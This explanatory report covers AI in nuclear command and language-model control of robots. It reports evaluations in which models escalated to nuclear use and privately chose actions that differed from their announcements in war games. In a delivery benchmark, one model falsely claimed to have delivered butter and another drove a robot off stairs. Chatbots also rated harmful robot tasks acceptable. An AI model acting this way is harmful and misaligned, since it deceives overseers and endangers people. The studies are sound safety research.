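In December 2025 the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* went further and demanded human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. Every other nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, according to Mennesson and Harjani's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026).

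Britain and France therefore opposed a resolution that quoted their own promise. The most likely explanation is that nuclear-armed states will make promises about their weapons but don't want other countries to set the terms. The US delegation said a companion resolution on military AI risked creating "a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. India, which had not supported the nuclear resolution either, told the UN in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls*, 2026). In December the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control, but all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted their conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use,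 urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026).

The United States and China returned to the subject in 2026. After a summit in September, China said that AI must stay under human control, and the United States announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these arrangements include no enforcement or verification. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Donald Trump and Xi had agreed that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Such an agreement would cover much more than nuclear weapons, but no written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military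 SI*.

Russia does not appear to have made a comparable promise about AI. In January 2022 it joined the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council in promising to maintain measures against unauthorised or unintended nuclear use, but their statement, which the state news agency TASS published in Russian, does not mention AI. In November 2026 Vladimir Putin signed a declaration with Trump and Xi that nuclear war must never be fought. He said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

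| Commitment | What people must control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French promise, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the decision | None |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
| US defence authorisation act for 2025 | Carrying out the president's decision | US law, but a statement of policy that Congress can change |
| UN resolution, 2025 | All nuclear command, control and communications systems | None |
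| Trump and Xi, 2026, as Bessent described it | Any "major military operation" | None |

Verification would be difficult even between friendly governments. Inspectors can count missiles and silos, but they would have to read a command system's software to know what it does, and reading it might show a rival how to disable the system. Even the counting no longer has a legal basis, because the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026, as Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* notes.

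### The false alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the heat of missile engines.

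Petrov later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He also knew the satellite system was new and didn't trust it, and the ground radars showed nothing. All of this came from outside the satellite system, which had rated its own warning as highly reliable.

An example with invented figures shows why outside knowledge matters. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000, and a real attack comes on one night in 100,000. False alarms outnumber genuine ones by 100 to one, so an alarm has about a 1% chance of being genuine. If a second sensor has the same error rate but fails for unrelated reasons, an alarm from both is about 91% likely to be genuine. If political tension raises the chance of an attack to one night in 1,000, an alarm from the first sensor alone is about 50% likely to be genuine.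 Petrov's alarm came in a tense month, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner.

Engineers could program a computer to do this sum, wait for the radars and treat a five-missile attack as implausible, but only if they thought of the problem first. The designers of the Soviet system had not prepared it for this pattern of sunlight, but Petrov could doubt the system without knowing what was wrong with it.

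One good decision doesn't prove that people are reliable, and Petrov thought that some of his colleagues would have passed the alarm on. The popular story that he alone prevented a nuclear war also exaggerates his role, because he had no power to launch anything and his superiors would have had to believe the warning too.

His job was part of the assessment stage. A government that replaced such an officer with software would probably break the Western promise of 2022, but it could still keep the one Biden and Xi made.

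### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) reports one of the first war games of this kind. Five language models, now several generations old, were tested in simulations where a single model played all eight countries. All five tended to escalate, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested three newer models in 2026: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each pair of models played six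 games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of its game against itself. The percentages for tactical use therefore correspond to 12, 11 and 9 sides, a total of 32 out of 42, or about three-quarters. In 95% of games, both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and demonstrations.

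All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because Payne had included random accidents that could replace a model's choice with a more violent one. GPT-5.2's own choices, a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, were already extreme. No model chose any of the eight options for concessions, even when it was losing. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

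Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its appearances in open-ended games and in all of its appearances in games with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of other features of those scenarios.

These results don't show what a deployed system would do. Nobody dies in a simulation, and a nuclear strike could win the game outright. Payne gave the leaders personalities, one of them with a high tolerance for risk, so the models were partly playing the roles he assigned. No people played the same games, so it is hard to know how much of the escalation came from the rules. However, Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China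 crisis. A military would use its own instructions and have staff to question the output. The governments that have made these promises say a person will decide whether to launch.

The experiment shows that a model can seem restrained under one set of conditions and escalate under another. An armed force that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games might have thought it a cautious adviser. A real nuclear alert has a very tight deadline, so a test without time pressure would be a poor guide to the advice a leader would get.

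### Minutes to decide

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, but one launched from a submarine near the coast could arrive in less than half that time. If detection takes two minutes, assessment five, and sending and carrying out the order another five, a leader has 18 minutes to decide during a 30-minute flight and no time during a 12-minute one.

If AI cut assessment from five minutes to one, the leader would gain four minutes in either case, which is a serious argument for using it. But the leader would give up some of the independent human checking that Petrov provided in 1983. If the other side then moved its missiles closer, the leader would lose the extra minutes but still rely on the software.

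Advice from AI systems raises a similar problem. A system might report that an attack is 97% certain and recommend one of three responses. A leader with six minutes to decide could not find out where the 97% came from, whether the sensors share a fault or which other responses the system left out. Approving the recommendation without these checks would still satisfy the government's promise of human control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on what machines recommend.

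Overruling the system would also be frightening. A leader who ignores a correct warning may lose the chance to retaliate, and an adviser who disputes a warning has to explain why the computer is wrong. The best protection is to make waiting safe, for example with submarines that can survive a first strike. They can retaliate hours later, so the leader doesn't have to trust a warning within minutes. Armed forces could also keep a separate team that assesses the raw sensor data without seeing the AI's conclusion. None of the promises requires such a team, which would cost money and use up some of the time that AI would save.

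### Why restraint has held

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and their governments control them directly. A start-up cannot release a nuclear command system as open-source software, and companies don't lose customers when a president insists on making the launch decision personally. Leaders also have a selfish reason to keep that decision, since a machine that could start a nuclear war would take power from them.

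Automating the decision also brings little military advantage to a country that can retaliate after an attack. A hidden submarine can wait for orders, unlike a jammed drone. And an accidental launch could destroy the country that made the mistake as well as its rival. So, unlike the two firms in the earlier example, each government has good reason to hold back even if it cannot verify what the other is doing.

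These reasons are weaker for a country with a small arsenal that fears a surprise attack on its leaders. The Soviet Union had a large arsenal, but the same fear led it to build Perimeter. Automation may also give a country an advantage in bargaining. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats can be more credible if an automated system backs them, because the leader is less able to withdraw them. Governments keep their command systems secret, so the evidence that restraint has held is largely their own statements.

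The incentives are different for warning and advice. Faster analysis could help a country survive, and a mistake would not necessarily launch a weapon by itself. Each government can reasonably fear that a rival with better AI will understand a crisis sooner, so it has a reason to automate the stages before the launch decision. The US–China promise of 2024 does not cover those stages.

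## Language models in control of robots

Anyone who can afford a robot can try connecting a language model to it, whereas only nine governments could automate a nuclear launch. Several robot makers already use language models in their machines, and they have made no promises like the ones governments have made about nuclear weapons. Such robots are not yet in most homes, mainly because they don't work well enough. In 2025 tests, models got lost in an ordinary office, but by 2026 a newer model could take control of an unfamiliar robot in minutes.

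### From a sentence to a movement

Most factory robots do not need a language model because engineers program them to repeat fixed movements, but a robot told to tidy a kitchen has to work out what that involves. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies such as Figure AI and Google DeepMind divide this job between two models. A language model, the planner, turns the instruction into steps such as "pick up the mug". A second model, the executor, turns each step and the camera images into grip positions and joint angles, which the robot's controller converts into motor commands. The planner then uses sensor data about the result to produce the next step. A software agent works in the same kind of loop, with a browser instead of motors.

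An error can enter at any stage. Suppose someone asks a robot for a cup of tea:

| Stage | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The person leaves something out | There are two cups, and one is a guest's |
| Plan | The language model picks an unsafe step | The route crosses a rug where a toddler is playing |
| Movement | The executor misjudges a grip or a distance | The cup tips |
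| Sensing | The robot misreads the scene or notices a change too late | The table's edge looks further away than it is |

Good sensing can help a robot correct some errors, but it can't undo an injury such as a scald. Pausing is also harder for a robot than for a software agent. A software agent can wait at a checkout page for an hour while its user decides, but a robot that is halfway down a step or carrying a pan of hot oil may have no safe way to wait.

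*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) describes a planning method called SayCan, in which a robot chooses from a fixed list of actions. The language model estimates how likely each action is to help with the instruction. The system multiplies this by the probability that the robot can carry out the action from where it is, and the robot takes the action with the highest product. If someone spills juice, "fetch a sponge" might score 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and "fetch the vacuum cleaner" 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the robot fetches the sponge. Neither probability measures danger, so the score may stay the same if the sponge is next to a lit gas ring, unless an engineer has added a separate check.

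### Passing the butter

Andon Labs, the company behind the AI-run shops, tested the planner separately in Butter-Bench. The benchmark used a small wheeled robot without arms, so the models needed no executor. Six models each attempted six parts of an office delivery, five times per part. Three people did the same tasks by remote control, using the same tools and without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance.

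| Task | Best model | Average of six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages by the exit | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 80% | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has left their desk | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until someone confirms taking the butter | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery | 40% | 27% | 100% |

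People completed 95% of the tasks, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% (12 of 30 attempts). Claude Opus 4.1 completed 11, so the ranking of the top models could be due to chance, but the gap between models and people is too large for that. A version of Gemini that Google had trained specially for robots scored 27%, lower than the general model. In one failed attempt, Grok 4 reported that it had delivered the butter and drove back to its charger six seconds later.

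Some failures would not matter in a home. In one run, Claude lost track of where it was while trying to get a better view of the packages and gave up without an answer. This counted as a failure, but Sharrock and colleagues point out that no answer is often better than an overconfident one.

More worryingly, some models steered the robot towards the stairs until the researchers explained that it had wheels. Even after that, one model took the robot too close while trying to photograph the stairs as a warning, and drove it off the edge. Engineers can mention the wheels in the instructions, but they cannot list every physical limit of a more complex robot.

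These models date from 2025, and the test used one robot in one building. Newer models may well do better.

### A robot dog, ten months apart

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) measured how much a model helps people who are new to robots. Eight Anthropic researchers, none of them a robotics expert, split at random into two teams and spent a day programming robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, while the other completed six, and it took about half as long on the tasks that both completed. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude had still not connected to its robot by lunch, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint.

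The experiment had only two teams and lasted one day, so it cannot give a precise estimate of the benefit. The participants were also used to working with Claude every day, which may have exaggerated the difference.

In August 2025, the organisers tried Claude Opus 4.1 without human help, and it could not connect to the robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated the test in June 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. It took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds to finish the four tasks that two human teams, one with Claude and one without, had both completed. The team with Claude had needed 181 minutes, and the other team 361. Anthropic had made no special effort to improve the model's robotics skills.

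Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball and knocked it towards the starting point, but couldn't control it well enough to bring it back. People using a hand controller managed this by watching the ball drift and correcting their next push. A researcher also plugged in the laptop and approved the model's commands.

In 2025, the difficulty of connecting to an unfamiliar robot protected people from badly judged or malicious uses of the robot, though nobody had designed it as a safeguard. Opus 4.7 failed at the last step, but its speed still matters because a model that can connect within minutes removes much of that protection.

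The 2025 trial also had a near miss. The team with Claude told its robot dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. The organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anyone. A person made the arithmetic mistake, and the program, largely written by Claude, carried out the command as given. It would be unwise to try to stop a heavy humanoid robot by grabbing it.

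### Instructions a robot should refuse

A language model that is good at planning a robot's actions can still carry out a harmful request. Azeem and colleagues asked four chatbots available in December 2023 to imagine controlling a robot and to rate the acceptability of 31 harmful tasks, including theft, blackmail and sabotage at work. Microsoft's Copilot rated one acceptable, Google's Gemini three, ChatGPT eight and HuggingChat ten. All four accepted taking away people's mobility aids, such as wheelchairs. ChatGPT and HuggingChat rejected a task labelled "sexual predation" but accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes.

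In another part of the study, two older language models chose how a robot should treat people described by traits such as disability or religion. GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to blind and paralysed people as partners in manufacturing work. It predicted a dirty room for a "gypsy" but not for a "Romani" person, although both words refer to the same people. A robot that relied on such guesses could ignore a colleague's warning because the colleague is blind.

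Azeem and colleagues consider a model unsafe for a general-purpose robot if it fails even once, much as engineers would ground a new aircraft if a critical part failed in its first tests. That standard is sensible for deciding whether to release a product, but it does not show how often a robot would cause harm. No robot moved in these tests, and each chatbot rated each task only once under each set of instructions. Azeem and colleagues also count it as a failure when a model rates a harmful task as feasible, as ChatGPT did for 17 of the 31, but a model that correctly rates stealing a wallet as feasible might still refuse to carry out the theft.

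The chatbots have long since been replaced, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. The recommendation is less outdated. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* summarises it as independent safety certification, like that in aviation or medicine. Newer models also had trouble when Sharrock and colleagues asked a robot for confidential information. Claude sent a picture of a laptop showing a confidential document, possibly because it did not recognise the document as confidential. GPT-5 declined to share pictures but revealed where the laptop was.

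Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests how well a model judges whether situations and actions are safe. Some of the questions come from real injury reports. According to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the score is the share of answers that match people's judgements. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) also tested giving models a "constitution", a written set of rules for a robot's behaviour. Automatically amending one such constitution raised agreement with people from 68.7% to 80.6%.

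The model's score of 80.6% means its answers still differed from people's on nearly one question in five. The benchmark concentrates on hazards, so this does not imply that a robot would do something dangerous in one job out of five. But a robot could still drop a kettle even if its model answered every question correctly. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a later version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, which adds videos and questions about physical limits. Google DeepMind combines the model's judgement with simpler systems closer to the motors, such as collision avoidance.

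### The hurry to sell robots

Robots already do useful work where people can arrange the surroundings to suit them. Roboticists interviewed for *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, said that warehouse robots pick items successfully more than 99% of the time. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs and claims 99% reliability. In a one-hour demonstration, Figure AI's humanoid sorted packages with a claimed accuracy of 95%, but took about four times as long as a person.

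Homes are harder because people move the furniture and every kitchen is different. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain considered folding laundry and tidying the household jobs closest to real use. They estimate that a robot that did laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability could find a large market even at about $20,000. At 90%, a robot that does ten jobs a day fails about once a day. Buyers might put up with that if the failure is a badly folded shirt, but a failure that injures someone counts the same in the reliability figure.

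Companies also have a reason to put their robots in homes before the robots are ready. Sharrock and colleagues suggest that robots could learn social behaviour from data collected in real homes and offices, once they are useful enough and have the necessary safeguards. A company that waits for those safeguards may find that a rival that did not wait has already collected the data.

Investors add to the pressure. Chinese robotics companies raised $3.4 billion in venture funding in 2025, 42% more than American ones, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, is preparing a $7 billion stock market listing. It is also working with Nvidia on a standard humanoid design, which should make it easier for other firms to compete.

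Investors valued Figure AI at $39 billion in September 2025, 15 times its value in early 2024, according to Ngo's *Engineer says he was fired* (2025). On 21 November, its former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, sued it for wrongful dismissal in a federal court in California. He alleges that the company dismissed several of his safety concerns because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). His lawyers say the company fired him days after his "most direct and documented safety complaints", according to Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025).

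Gruendel claims that in impact tests the F.02 robot produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult's skull, according to Robotics & Automation News (2025). He also says a malfunctioning robot cut a gash three-quarters of an inch deep in a steel refrigerator door. Figure AI denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance.

The complaint gives only his side. Even if his measurements are right, the robot would not be unusual in a factory, where ordinary welding arms can also kill. The measurements would matter much more for a robot that works next to people.

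### What carries over from the factory

Factories have long protected workers from dangerous robots by keeping the two apart. A fence works whatever the software does, so it protects people from a language model's bad plan as well as from a programmer's mistake. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that can handle items from books to bags of sweets, still works in a zone without people. A robot that helps someone out of bed can't be fenced off, because it has to touch the person.

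ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, requires a risk assessment of the whole installation, including the robot's task and surroundings. This is manageable when an arm welds the same joint thousands of times, because an engineer can check every point it passes through. If a robot accepts any request in ordinary language, nobody can list its tasks in advance. One solution, which Azeem and colleagues also consider, is to approve the robot only for particular jobs and places. A hospital could allow a robot to carry linen along two corridors and use software that the language model cannot change to block everything else.

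Force limits also still work when a language model controls the robot, because they act on the motors regardless of the plan. For robots that share a workspace with people, the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 sets different limits for different parts of the human body. But an assessor has to know what the robot is holding, because even a gentle push with a kitchen knife can stab someone. Limits on the joints also don't help much if a 60-kilogram humanoid falls on someone.

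An emergency stop is more complicated on a humanoid robot than on an arm bolted to the floor. Cutting power to the arm usually makes it safe because brakes hold its joints in place, but a two-legged robot that loses power collapses and may fall on the person who pressed the button. In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization was drafting a separate standard for robots that must keep balancing to stay upright. An existing standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, dates from 2014, long before anyone used a language model to control one.

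Some robots can work without a fence because they stop when a person comes too close. Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot approaches at 1 metre per second. The safety system reacts in 0.2 seconds, and the robot takes another 0.5 seconds to brake. In that time the person covers 1.12 metres and the robot 0.45, so the system has to detect the person when they are still about 1.6 metres apart. If the signal had to pass through a language model that took three seconds to respond, the distance would be almost 9 metres, so the stop has to work independently of the language model.

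In a small kitchen, a robot that stopped whenever someone came within 1.6 metres would rarely finish the washing-up. A slower robot could let people come closer before it stopped, and a robot with a short list of approved jobs would be easier to assess. Both restrictions make the robot less useful, so a company that wants to sell a general household helper will be reluctant to accept them.
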